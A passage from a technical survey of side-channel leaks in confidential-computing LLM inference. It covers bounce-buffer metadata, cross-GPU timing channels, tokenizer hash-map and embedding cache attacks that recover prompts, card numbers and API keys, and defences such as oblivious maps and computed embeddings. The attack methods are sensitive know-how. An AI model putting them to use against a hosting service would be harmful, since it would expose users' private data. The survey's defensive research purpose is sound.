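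The CPU also has to start the programs that run on the GPU, called kernels. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used a test program that imitates a 36-layer model and launches about 181 kernels per step. Software can instead record the whole sequence once, as a "CUDA graph", and start it with a single launch. The GPU then computes every layer in its own memory. If the sampler also runs on the GPU, only the chosen token numbers have to return to the CPU. A copy engine encrypts them into the bounce buffer, and the CPU decrypts them and looks up their text. In Yin and Wang's simplest configuration, this took one transfer of about 512 bytes, or four bytes per conversation.

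The host can read the bounce buffer throughout, so it sees the length, timing and order of the encrypted messages. It cannot tell which token the model chose, because every token number takes up the same space. It also cannot tell when a token repeats, because the GPU's channels, unlike SEV-SNP's memory encryption, use a counter that increases with every message, so the same token encrypts differently each time. The cache attack on table-based AES also seems not to apply, because the driver normally appears to use the CPU's built-in AES instructions. When Yin and Wang disabled those instructions, two-way transfer speed fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s.

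Judging from the design, the host should still be able to learn the lengths of prompts and answers. Each decode pass produces a similar group of transfers, so if the server handles one conversation at a time, the host can count the groups to find the answer's length. With 128 conversations, a drop in the returned message from 512 to 508 bytes would suggest that one had ended, unless the server pads the message to a fixed size. The size of the transfer that carries the prompt's token numbers should also reveal the prompt's length. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Yin and Wang tested this, and the host can learn some of this information from network traffic anyway. Moving part of the KV cache to CPU memory produces far larger encrypted transfers.

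### Metadata and timing in NVIDIA's design

Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined what the bounce buffers expose. They attached an H100 to a SEV-SNP virtual machine, modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to log its activity, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor. They ran small test programs rather than a language model.

Their most concrete finding is that the driver encrypts the contents of the commands it sends to the GPU's system processor, which manages the GPU's resources, but leaves the headers in plaintext. The headers include a sequence number, the number of slots the command fills, and pointers to the next slots to read and write. A table in the same memory lists the addresses of all the slots. The table's first entry is its own address, so the host can find it by checking the start of each 4,096-byte page for a value that matches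 the page's location. The host can then follow commands as they arrive. Gu and colleagues write that when a command fills more than one slot, an observer can infer its type "with high accuracy", but they give no figure.

They also timed 4,394 memory transfers handled by the system processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference within that smaller range. Because they recorded these times inside the guest's driver, the experiment doesn't show that a host could reliably measure the difference from outside.

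In all, they identified six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | What the experiments showed | What Gu and colleagues inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the system processor | Encrypted contents, plaintext headers and pointers | A host could identify some commands, or reorder, repeat and drop them |
| Transfers by the system processor | Encrypted data; large transfers take longer | A host could learn transfer sizes from timing |
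| Reports of GPU memory faults | Encrypted reports; the host can read a pointer that advances with each one | Low risk, because faults are rare |
| Unified memory, which gives CPU and GPU one address space | Unprotected queue and completion signals in the setup channel; encrypted work afterwards | A host could redirect the queue, but signature checks should reject altered commands |
| Erasing freed GPU memory | Signed but readable commands; unprotected completion signals | A host could watch erasures and forge the signals |
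| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on GPUs | Which encryption keys the driver fetches | The driver should encrypt data, kernel settings and command queues |

The CUDA path matters most here because it carries the model's data and starts its kernels, but the evidence about it is the weakest. CUDA's own driver is closed-source, and Gu and colleagues call their account of it "reasoned speculation".

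Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured an extra 12 microseconds for each kernel launch in confidential mode and attribute it to the encrypted command channel to the system processor. If Asad and Grunseid are right, each launch may leave one of the plaintext headers that Gu and colleagues found, and the host could count the launches in a step. Gu and colleagues, however, expect CUDA to use other, better-protected channels. The disagreement would matter for software that chooses its kernels according to the text, but it hardly matters for a dense model, which launches the same kernels whatever the prompt contains.

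Confidential mode also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register locations, and 1,042 of them still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA hasn't published what these registers do, so it is hard to judge whether the values reveal anything useful. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

### Hopper and Blackwell

Sources disagree on whether a confidential GPU encrypts its own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does, but Gu and colleagues write that data must be in plaintext there for the GPU to process it. The ACM Queue article describes firewalls that let Hopper work on the data at full speed, and Yin and Wang, at the confidential-computing company Phala, describe Blackwell the same way. On their B300, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed and a test of memory traffic at 91.2%. The firewall account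 is more convincing because Asad and Grunseid took NVIDIA's security guarantees as given and measured only performance.

A working firewall is as good as encryption against an attacker limited to software, but the difference matters if the attacker has physical access. The H100 and B300 have their memory chips inside the GPU package, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe it. The RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card that also supports confidential mode, uses GDDR7 memory, which normally sits on the circuit board outside the package. That could make it easier to probe, but Yin and Wang tested only the card's performance.

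The two generations differ more clearly in how they protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs used when a model is too large for one. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a mode for Hopper in which each confidential virtual machine gets a single GPU. Another mode, Protected PCIe, gives one customer a whole group of connected GPUs but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, according to NVIDIA release notes quoted in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*. In a reply, one poster concedes that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic but argues that equipment to decode NVLink may be difficult to obtain. The traffic can include intermediate results computed from a prompt, so it could expose far more than the sizes and times of encrypted messages.

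Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic, according to a reply in another thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. According to the same thread, software support for the B200 was still to come in a later release. On its developer blog, NVIDIA lists confidential mode with NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers. Yin and Wang confirmed that the driver reported this encryption on a B300, and they moved data between two GPUs at 510 GB/s.

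On these servers, the host runs the Fabric Manager, which configures the switches between GPUs, and customers cannot use attestation to verify it or the routes it sets. Encryption should keep the traffic's contents secret even if the host misroutes it, but it doesn't hide how much data each GPU sends. Yin and Wang did not test what a host could learn from that.

Both generations still rely on bounce buffers. Intel and AMD are developing a replacement, called trusted I/O, in which an attested GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. Gu and colleagues report that Linux gained initial support for such links in version 6.19, in February 2026. Trusted I/O could remove the exposed headers and queues from shared memory, but someone monitoring the link could probably still see the size and timing of its traffic.

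### Side-channel experiments on GPUs

The host can see much of the GPU's communication directly, while another customer on the same machine has to infer it from contention, the slowdown that occurs when two programs use the same hardware. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with NVLink. Transfers slow down when another program uses the same link, and some of the GPU's performance counters add up all users' traffic on it. A spy program could use these signals to recognise which of 18 scientific and deep-learning applications was running, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of up to 97.78%. It could also tell which 3D character the rendering program Blender was drawing. The Blender attack also worked between separate virtual machines on Google's cloud, with an F1 score above 88%.

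The *NVBleed* experiments used P100 and V100 GPUs, which predate confidential mode, and did not try to recover a prompt or an answer. Encrypting NVLink wouldn't change the number of bytes a counter records. However, Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tools turn off in confidential mode, which should make the counters harder to reach. An attacker's own virtual machine doesn't have to be in that mode, though, so only a test on recent hardware would show whether the attack still works.

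*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on language models. The attacker rents one GPU while the victim uses another in the same machine, with no NVLink between them. The attacker repeatedly reads its own buffer in the machine's main memory and times the reads. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, the reads take longer, because both GPUs use the same memory controller.

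The delay depends on how many different pages the victim writes to. Before a GPU can access main memory, a unit called the IOMMU must translate the address, and it caches only recent translations. A victim that writes to many pages makes the IOMMU fetch more translations from main memory, which adds to the contention. At a constant 4 GB/s, writes spread over a large area slowed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes that reused a small area produced no such slowdown. The signal disappeared when Song and colleagues turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on.

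The attack was tested on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that kept some of their weights in main memory. Such a model writes to main memory throughout generation, so the duration of the slowdown indicates the length of the answer. The attacker's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths when the experimenters fixed those lengths in advance, and 0.71 to 0.80 when the model determined where each answer ended. Both results depend on separating one request from the next, which succeeded in six of nine test runs on the larger models. Requests also had to be a couple of seconds apart, which limits the attack on a busy server.

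The attacker could sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals. Balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for refusals and answers) reached 95.5% on a small Qwen model. The method failed on Mistral-7B, which gave full-length answers to most of the prompts it was expected to refuse. It also failed to detect activity on a more typical server that ran vLLM and moved its KV cache to main memory in short bursts.

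Song and colleagues do not report using confidential mode, which may block their attack as a side effect. It sends all its transfers through bounce buffers, and in their tests ordinary transfers through a bounce buffer gave no signal, presumably because they reuse a small area of memory. Confidential mode's restrictions on GPU timers might not stop the attack, because the attack relies on the GPU's global timer, which Asad and Grunseid could still use in that mode.

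Two other attacks from 2026 come closer to observing the model's own memory accesses. *PAGE404* concerns NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU and moves frequently used pages from CPU to GPU memory. An operator can divide the GPU into partitions, but they all share the hardware that counts accesses to these pages. A customer in one partition can therefore identify a language model in another and measure the lengths of its inputs and outputs. The conference reviewers' summary doesn't mention confidential mode.

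*SLAC* (2026) recovered text from models running on an Apple M1, whose GPU is not a confidential GPU. The M1's CPU and GPU share a cache, and by watching it from the CPU, the attacker identified keywords in prompts with up to 94.8% accuracy and output tokens with up to 88.9%. The targets were two small models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium.

| Work | Hardware | Observer | Confidential mode | Victim | Information obtained |
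|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | H100 with SEV-SNP | Host | On | Test programs | Command metadata; link between transfer size and time |
| *NVBleed* | P100, V100 | Another customer | Not available on these GPUs | Scientific and deep-learning programs, Blender | Which program or 3D character |
| Song and colleagues | RTX 6000 Ada and Blackwell RTX GPUs | Customer on another GPU | Not reported | Language models partly in main memory | Answer length, sometimes refusal |
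| *PAGE404* | GH200 | Customer on the same GPU | Not mentioned in the reviewers' summary | Language models | Model identity, input and output lengths |
| *SLAC* | Apple M1 | Program on the CPU | Not a confidential GPU | Two small language models | Prompt keywords, output tokens |

As of October 2026, no published attack appears to have recovered the wording of a prompt or an answer from a GPU in confidential mode. This may be partly because, as Gu and colleagues note, most attacks on GPU hardware need the attacker and the victim to share direct access to the GPU, whereas a confidential virtual machine usually has its GPU to itself. But *SLAC* shows that a GPU's memory accesses can reveal text to anyone who can observe them, so keeping the text secret depends heavily on Lee and colleagues' assumption that the host cannot observe them.

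## Tokenizer and embedding lookups

The host can observe the addresses of the tokenizer's lookups on the CPU, which depend on the text, regardless of how much of the GPU's memory it can see. Hornetz and colleagues used these lookups to recover whole prompts from a TDX guest, which is the clearest leak that researchers have demonstrated in language-model inference. The embedding layer does a similar lookup, reading one table row per token. Two other groups recovered text from those reads, but on ordinary computers without a TEE.

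### From a hash bucket to a word

The tokenizer keeps its vocabulary in a hash map. A hash function turns a piece of text into a bucket number, and each bucket has a short list of entries that pair a piece of text with its token number. To find "Hello", the tokenizer computes the bucket number and goes through that bucket's list until it reaches the matching entry. Neighbouring entries in a list usually lie on different memory pages, so each step of the search usually touches a new page.

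An open model's vocabulary and hash function are public, so a host that also knows where each entry lies in memory can follow each lookup and see where it stops. The host combines page blocking with cache probing to find which 64-byte lines of each page the tokenizer used. The tokenizer also accesses one particular page after every lookup, so the host can see where one lookup ends and the next begins.

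In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, the tokenizer looks up "Hello" and then "_World", where the underscore stands for a space.

| Page accessed | Entries in the cache lines used (bucket) | What the host can infer |
|---|---|---|
| First | "PAINT" (2,813) | The search is in bucket 2,813 |
| Second | "Hello" (2,813) or "fection" (1,712) | "Hello", because the bucket matches |
| Marker page | None | The search stopped at "Hello" |
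| Third | "_Gener" (3,642) or "ledge" (5,214) | Not yet clear |
| Fourth | "thereum" (3,642) | The search is in bucket 3,642 |
| Fifth | "_World" (3,642) or "PE" (6,324) | "_World", because the bucket matches |
| Marker page | None | The search stopped at "_World" |

The host has now read both words without decrypting anything. If a search touches only one page, there may be no second entry to confirm the bucket. In that case, the host picks the candidate closest to the start of the page, a guess that was right most of the time.

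Real traces are noisy because byte-pair encoding looks up many fragments before it produces the final tokens. When a fragment isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer reaches the end of a list without a match, and the host wrongly records the last entry as a hit. Once the tokenizer has split a stretch of text, though, it looks up the final tokens in their original order, so the recovered text contains the prompt as a readable passage among stray tokens. For a test prompt that began "Please reverse", the tokenizer first looked up fragments such as "le", "ea" and "verse", and later looked up "Please" and "_reverse" in sequence.

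### Recovering prompts from a TDX guest

The host first has to find the entries in memory. The entries for Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens fill 2,175 pages in llama.cpp. The guest's operating system scatters these pages, but each entry keeps its position within its page. The host therefore needs to locate only one entry per page to find all the others on that page.

To locate a token, the attacker sends a prompt that repeats it about ten times, another that repeats it twice as often, and a third that repeats a different token. The token's page shows about twice as many accesses for the second prompt as for the first, and none for the third. This usually left about three candidate pages, which could be distinguished by the order of accesses. Locating each page took about 10 seconds, and locating all of them took roughly six hours. The method was nearly perfectly accurate. Hornetz and colleagues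 calculate that testing 50 tokens at a time would cut the number of prompts from about 4,000 to about 120. The resulting map stays valid until the tokenizer's process restarts.

They then tested the recovery itself on a Xeon 6736P, with llama.cpp in a single-core TDX guest that had 8 GB of memory. The victims were the one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Each model received 500 one-sentence questions from a Stanford reading-comprehension dataset, and the host saw each question only once. GPT5-nano, a small language model, then picked the likely prompt out of the clutter. The score for a recovered text P′ against the original P was

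similarity = 1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|),

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and |P| is the length of P. One missing letter in "Hello World" gives a score of about 91%.

The average scores were 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3, but scores varied widely between prompts. The attack recovered 287 of the 500 prompts exactly for Llama and 316 for Gemma, while 26 prompts for Llama and 14 for Gemma scored below 50%. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62.1 milliseconds for Llama and 346 milliseconds for Gemma, a delay that few users would notice.

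GPT5-nano may have repaired some errors by guessing, since questions are fairly predictable. Hornetz and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment, which used no language model to clean up the output. They generated 500 fictitious customer profiles and counted an item as stolen only if it appeared word for word in the raw output. The attack recovered the US Social Security number in 90.8% of profiles for Llama and 99.8% for Gemma. It recovered the card number, expiry date and security code together in 79.2% of profiles for Llama and 93.6% for Gemma. A three-digit security code might appear in the raw output by chance, but a 16-digit card number would not, so these results are strong evidence that the trace itself contains the information.

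The attack had a lower success rate on home addresses because a single wrong character counted as a failure. With Llama, it often turned the full stop in an abbreviation such as "Ave." into a slash, but an attacker could still easily understand the address.

The attack requires a malicious or compromised host that can send prompts to the service. It also requires the model's vocabulary, but not its weights. Keeping a fine-tuned model's weights secret therefore gives no protection if the model uses a public model's tokenizer, as most do. A company that built its own secret vocabulary would be safe from the attack in this form.

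All the accuracy figures are conditional on the six-hour search succeeding. The experiments also used one core and one prompt at a time. A busy server may tokenize several customers' prompts at once, which would mix their lookups in the trace. The published results don't show how well the attack would separate them. Hornetz and colleagues still took the risk to real services seriously enough to notify Apple, Anthropic, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2025.

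### Why a GPU does not remove the leak

The model ran on the CPU in these experiments, but the attack recorded only the tokenizer's lookups, which stay in CPU memory even when a GPU runs the model. Attaching a confidential GPU to the guest therefore seems unlikely to make a difference, although Hornetz and colleagues didn't test this.

The answer is exposed in a similar way when it returns from the GPU. The detokenizer uses each token number as an index into an array of text pieces. In llama.cpp, each array element takes up 40 bytes and a cache line holds 64, so two elements never fit inside one line and only one can straddle any given boundary between lines. If the program reads a whole element, the line or pair of lines it touches identifies the token. Hornetz and colleagues expect the detokenizer to leak about as much as the tokenizer, but did not carry out this attack.

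### Watching embedding rows without a TEE

The embedding table gives an observer cleaner information than the tokenizer, because the inference program reads only the rows for tokens the model processes. It also exposes the model's answer, since each new token becomes input for the next step. In the two attacks on this table, the attacker is an ordinary program on the victim's computer with no special privileges, which is much weaker than a malicious host.

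Both attacks use a method called Flush+Reload. The spy removes a chosen line of memory from the processor's caches, waits, and then times a read of that line. A fast read means another program has used the line in the meantime. In a calibration test in *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025), a read took about 100 cycles if the line was in the cache and 370 if it wasn't. The method works only if the spy and victim share the same physical copy of the data. They often do, because programs such as llama.cpp map the model file directly into memory, and the operating system gives every program that opens the file the same copy.

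Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, monitored every row of the embedding table. They attacked five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Falcon 3, Mistral and Phi-3.5-mini), running in llama.cpp on a desktop. Recent Intel processors fetch data that a program seems likely to need soon, and this filled the cache with rows the victim had never used. As a result, a standard version of the attack produced about 5.6 million false hits per second. Even after they worked around this, the attack missed some tokens and recorded others that the model hadn't processed.

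The rhythm of decoding helps to correct these errors. A model takes roughly the same time *T* for each token of the answer, so genuine hits arrive at regular intervals, while false ones arrive at random. Gao and colleagues estimate the rate f = 1/T from the trace and compute, for each hit at time t(k),

f × (t(k) − t(k−1)).

A value near 1 is normal, a value near 2 suggests that the spy missed a token, and a value well below 1 suggests a false hit. Phi-3.5-mini produced about 100 tokens per second, and their regular timing was clearly visible in the trace.

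They trained a language model to read the noisy token list together with these intervals and write out the corrected answer. Without the intervals, the similarity of the recovered answers (measured by the same kind of character comparison as above) fell by 12.7 points. When they left out the language model and just joined the observed tokens, it fell by 10.3 points. So without the timing, the language model did not help and seems to have made the text slightly worse. The timing also separates the prompt from the answer, because the prompt's tokens arrive in one dense burst.

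The computer processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, so their lookups come in a burst and the spy can't tell their order. Gao and colleagues trained a second language model to put the tokens in order, using the recovered answer as a guide. This worked well for short prompts and badly for long ones. Character similarity to the original text averaged 94.8% for recovered answers and 82.7% for recovered prompts, but dropped to between 32% and 34% for prompts of about 200 tokens.

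Cosine similarity, which compares meaning, is much higher, at 98.7% for answers and 98.0% for prompts. (The abstract swaps these two figures, as does the account of the attack in *LLMs in Cloud*.) But it can be high even when the wording is wrong. When Gao and colleagues reconstructed prompts from the answers alone, without the prompt's cache data, they still reached 91.5%, compared with 96.9% with the data. Adding the data raised character similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%, which is better evidence of how much the observed tokens help. For a long prompt, the attack recovers the topic and most of the vocabulary, but not the wording.

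Adiletta and Sunar monitored only a few hundred rows at a time. Their spy process checks the rows in turn, so a longer list covers more tokens but makes it more likely that a row will leave the cache before the process returns to it. The best compromise was around 200 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B and a list of the most frequent English words, the spy process detected up to 40% of the answer's tokens in a single attempt. This figure probably overstates how much the attack revealed, because the most frequent words are mostly ones like "the" and "to".

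The results for random API keys, which programs use as passwords, are more worrying. The keys consisted only of digits and the letters a to f, so a short list of tokens covers most of each key. The spy typically recovered 80 to 90% of a key the first time it appeared. By replacing tokens it had already found with new candidates, the spy recovered the whole key after 18 appearances with 200 tokens on the list, or 9 with 400.

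The two papers give different explanations for why the attack works when the model runs on a GPU. Adiletta and Sunar suspect that NVIDIA's unified memory keeps a copy of the embedding table in CPU memory. Gao and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that most software for running models locally leaves the embedding lookup on the CPU by default. They tested ten such programs in GPU mode and could attack all except Hugging Face's Transformers, the only one that performed the lookup on the GPU. Their explanation fits these results better. A confidential GPU can hide the embedding table's addresses only if the serving software performs the lookup there, so a customer would have to check where the lookup runs.

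### Embedding lookups inside a TEE

Flush+Reload doesn't carry over directly to a confidential virtual machine, because outside programs don't share the guest's private memory. A malicious host has other ways to observe accesses to the same embedding rows, but neither group tested them.

Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, demonstrated the basic leak in SGX. They attacked an embedding layer of the kind online shops use to recommend products, where a row might represent an item the customer has bought. The table had 256 rows of 64 numbers each. They used a variant of Prime+Probe on the shared cache, and a delay in one part of the cache revealed which row the enclave had read.

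In this small demonstration, the attacker watched 25 parts of the cache, averaged ten measurements for each, knew the table's physical address, and could tell when the lookup began. The result shows that SGX doesn't hide an embedding lookup. Following a language model's answer is harder because the table has tens of thousands of rows, though each row is larger, and the attacker has to identify each token on the first attempt.

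### Hiding the lookups

A tokenizer can avoid the leak by storing its vocabulary in a data-oblivious map. Hornetz and colleagues put Llama 3.2's vocabulary into an existing map of this kind. A lookup took 52 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary hash map, depending on the space reserved for each entry's text, but ordinary lookups are so fast that the slower ones still took only microseconds per token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would need a few extra milliseconds, much less than the model takes to process it.

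Every entry in the map must be the same size. Llama 3.2's longest token is 128 bytes. Smaller entries save memory but leave out the longest tokens. A limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 tokens, though these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. A limit of 8 bytes excludes about 10% of the text's tokens, which is too many. Smaller entries also had larger relative slowdowns, because the tokenizer has to perform more lookups and merges.

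Hornetz and colleagues measured these times on a desktop processor, not in a TDX guest, where they may differ. The map hides only which entry each lookup finds. The number of fragments a tokenizer tries also depends on the text, so a complete defence would have to hide or fix that number too. Making the hash function random and secret would add less overhead, but Hornetz and colleagues don't consider this a complete solution, because other attacks might work even if the attacker doesn't know which entry is in which bucket.

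For embeddings, the simplest protection is a linear scan of the whole table. Umar and colleagues compared it with two versions of oblivious RAM (ORAM) and with a method that has no table at all. Their preferred method, deep hash embedding, computes a token's vector from its number. For a token number *x*, it first calculates *k* values

y(i) = ((a(i)·x + b(i)) mod p) mod m, for i = 1 … k,

where a(i), b(i), *p* and *m* are fixed integers. It scales these values to lie between −1 and 1 and passes them through several dense layers, which produce the embedding. The program reads the same constants and weights in the same order for every token, so the addresses reveal nothing about *x*.

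The tests ran all the methods inside SGX on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The prompt was 256 tokens long. The times below are in milliseconds.

| Method | Prefill, 1 request | Decode step, 1 request | Prefill, 12 requests | Decode step, 12 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 | 37.2 | 3,114.4 | 117.6 |
| Linear scan | 534.7 | 57.1 | 7,982.0 | 139.6 |
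| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 | 51.5 | 41,204.9 | 268.7 |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 | 38.6 | 3,980.2 | 126.9 |
| Computed embedding | 190.0 | 38.9 | 3,242.5 | 118.9 |

Computed embeddings added less than 5% to each of these times. Circuit ORAM was slightly faster for a single decode step, but it slowed prefill by more than a third because it has to process the prompt's tokens one at a time.

Computed embeddings require retraining. Umar and colleagues had to fine-tune the whole of GPT-2, not just its embedding layer, and the new model was slightly worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 15.0 instead of 14.6. A provider may not want to retrain a much larger model for this, and the experiment doesn't show whether quality would hold up at that scale. The linear scan needs no retraining, and its relative overhead during decode should be lower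 in a larger model. For Llama 2 7B, the 262 megabytes scanned per token are small compared with the roughly 13 gigabytes of weights that the program has to read anyway.

The same approach protects the choice of the next token if the model always takes the most likely one. The program can scan all the scores and keep the highest without branching, which took less than 0.4% of generation time. Umar and colleagues don't describe an equivalent for samplers that draw at random among several likely tokens.

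A service that runs the model on a CPU has to protect both the tokenizer and embedding lookups, because an oblivious tokenizer or computed embeddings would each protect only one of them. Umar and colleagues avoid the tokenizer problem by assuming that the user's device converts text to token numbers and back, so the server's host has no tokenizer or detokenizer to watch. This is practical for an open tokenizer, but the service would have to accept token numbers instead of text, and every user would need software that matches the model's vocabulary.

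## Attention: dense and sparse

Even if a service hides its tokenizer and embedding lookups, a host that can see the model's memory accesses can still observe the later layers. Dense attention reveals little to that host because it reads every earlier key and value, whatever their attention weights. Many newer models save time by skipping the tokens that matter least, so their memory accesses can expose those weights.

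### How dense attention reads the cache

To process a whole prompt, the software stacks the tokens' queries, keys and values into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, with one row per token, and computes

S = Q·Kᵀ / √d,  P = softmax(S),  O = P·V.

*S* holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns these scores into weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials in its row.

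For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, *S* would have 10 billion entries, so current software computes it in small tiles and never stores all of it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, in *FlashAttention-4*, use tiles of 128 by 128 tokens. For each query *q*, the program keeps the highest score so far (*m*), a running total of the exponentials (*ℓ*) and an unfinished output (*o*). It reads a tile of keys, computes the scores s(j) = q·k(j) / √d, and raises *m* to a new maximum *m′* if any of them is higher. It then reads the tile's values and updates the totals:

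ℓ′ = exp(m − m′)·ℓ + Σ exp(s(j) − m′)

o′ = exp(m − m′)·o + Σ exp(s(j) − m′)·v(j)

The factor exp(m − m′) corrects the old totals for the new maximum. After the last tile, o / ℓ equals the output of the full calculation, apart from rounding.

A token whose score is 20 below the maximum contributes about two billionths as much as the top token, but the program still reads its key and value. When the model generates the token after position *t*, the loop runs over ⌈t/128⌉ tiles, and each tile's position determines its address. Two texts of the same length therefore produce the same trace, as data-obliviousness requires. The trace reveals the length of the text and the dimensions of the model, but not how much weight each token received.

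### Exceptions in real software

Serving software complicates this loop in several ways, most of them harmless. During prefill, a causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones, so the program skips pairs of query and key tiles in which every key comes after every query. Which pairs it skips depends only on token positions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has eight tiles of queries and eight of keys, and the program processes 36 of the 64 pairs.

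Batching lets a server process several conversations in one pass, with a separate loop over each conversation's cache. An observer may learn the length of every conversation in the batch, but nothing more about the text. Software may also choose a different kernel for a long cache, for example to divide the work among more processor cores. An observer who detects the switch learns that the length has passed some threshold, but could also learn this by counting reads.

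The text does affect whether FlashAttention-4 corrects its old totals, because that depends on the attention scores. Corrections take time, and small increases in the maximum don't require them. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) explains that the program keeps using an old maximum until the running one exceeds it by more than a threshold, which *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) gives as 8. But the correction only changes numbers already on the chip, and a separate group of threads carries it out alongside the main work. It shouldn't affect which keys and values the GPU reads, and any effect on timing is probably small.

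The Skip Softmax option in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM serving library is a more serious exception. The program computes the scores for a block of keys, and if the highest is too far below the running maximum, it skips the rest of that block's calculation and never loads its values. It still reads every key, but its reads of the values show which parts of the text carried attention weight. A customer who chose a model with dense attention might not realise that the serving software had made it sparse.

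### Exponential functions

Softmax also depends on the code that computes exponentials. So do many activation functions, the simple functions a network applies to each neuron's total input. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) showed that such code can leak a neural network's weights from an SGX enclave.

The exponential function in Intel's standard library for SGX has 11 return cases. If the input is above about 88.72, the result is too large to represent and the function returns after 17 instructions. It returns after 18 for a very negative input and takes longer for ordinary inputs. A host that single-steps the enclave can count the instructions and identify the case.

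Suppose a neuron has one input *i*, a secret weight *w* and a secret bias *b*. The attacker changes *i* by binary search until the function is on the border between two cases, which gives

i·w + b = 88.72168.

One equation isn't enough to find two unknowns, so the attacker repeats the search with other inputs and other borders, then solves the equations together. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns and needs 12 equations.

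Spielman and colleagues attacked a small network that predicts insurance costs, running in TensorFlow Microlite, a library for microcontrollers. The network's first layer had 100 neurons and 1,200 secret parameters. The average error fell below 1% after about 20 runs of the network per parameter (24,000 in total) plus a short calibration, but the worst error was about 560 times the average. With 55 runs per parameter, the average error was 19 times smaller and the worst 31 times smaller. Earlier attacks that used only a model's outputs needed around 100 runs per parameter, though on a different kind of network.

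Deeper layers were harder to recover because the attacker can't choose their inputs directly. In a second network, which used the sigmoid function, the attack recovered the first layer but not the second. Sigmoid outputs only numbers between 0 and 1, so the attacker could not push the second layer's inputs far enough to determine the signs of its weights.

Spielman and colleagues left transformers to future work, and their attack in its current form would probably not recover a language model's weights. A user can submit tokens but not arbitrary numbers, and transformers normally rescale the vectors before each attention layer. Spielman and colleagues acknowledge that this rescaling might defeat their fast search.

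A simple softmax could leak information about the prompt. Suppose it finds the highest score first and then calls the SGX library's exponential function for each token. The top token's argument is exactly zero, which the function handles as a special case. The function also switches code paths at about −0.35 and −1.04. A host that counted instructions could therefore tell which earlier token received the most weight, and which others received at least 35% as much. Memory accesses to the keys and values would not reveal this, because the loop reads all of them.

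This follows from the function's code, but nobody appears to have demonstrated it, and it would be slow. Single-stepping on TDX takes 3.7 milliseconds per instruction. With 1,000 earlier tokens and 17 instructions per exponential, tracing one attention head (one of the parallel copies of attention within a layer) would take about a minute. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads across its layers. Tracing all of them would take almost 18 hours per generated token, so an attacker would have to pick a few informative heads.

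Most current libraries don't seem to have this weakness in softmax. Spielman and colleagues surveyed several and found data-dependent branches in TensorFlow Microlite's softmax, but not in TensorFlow's or TensorFlow Lite's. PyTorch's softmax was safe only when it used AVX, a set of instructions that process several numbers at once, so code using them tends to avoid branches. PyTorch checks whether the processor supports AVX, but inside an SGX enclave the result usually comes through the untrusted operating system. A malicious host could falsely report that AVX is unavailable, forcing PyTorch to use the branching version.

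On GPUs, FlashAttention-4 uses a dedicated hardware unit for most exponentials. It computes another 10 to 25% of each row with a short polynomial, after splitting the exponent into a whole number and a fraction:

2^x = 2^⌊x⌋ · 2^(x − ⌊x⌋).

Neither method needs a branch that depends on *x*. But library developers chose such methods for speed, and a later change could easily bring the branches back. In TensorFlow Microlite, the ReLU function had no branch under the compiler's usual settings but gained one when Spielman and colleagues turned optimisation off. Their survey didn't include llama.cpp, so its softmax would need a separate check before anyone relied on it in a TEE.

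### Reading only selected tokens

Dense attention requires a lot of computation in long conversations, so many models now read only part of the cache. The simplest method is a sliding window, in which the layer at position *t* reads only the *w* most recent positions, *t* − *w* + 1 to *t*, whatever they contain. The trace depends only on *t*, so a sliding window leaks no more than dense attention.

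Other models choose what to read according to its content. Quest, a method from 2024, scores blocks of the cache against the current query and reads only the best ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced a method that selects individual tokens, called DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component called the lightning indexer stores an extra, shorter key for each token and gives every earlier token *s* a score against the current token *t*:

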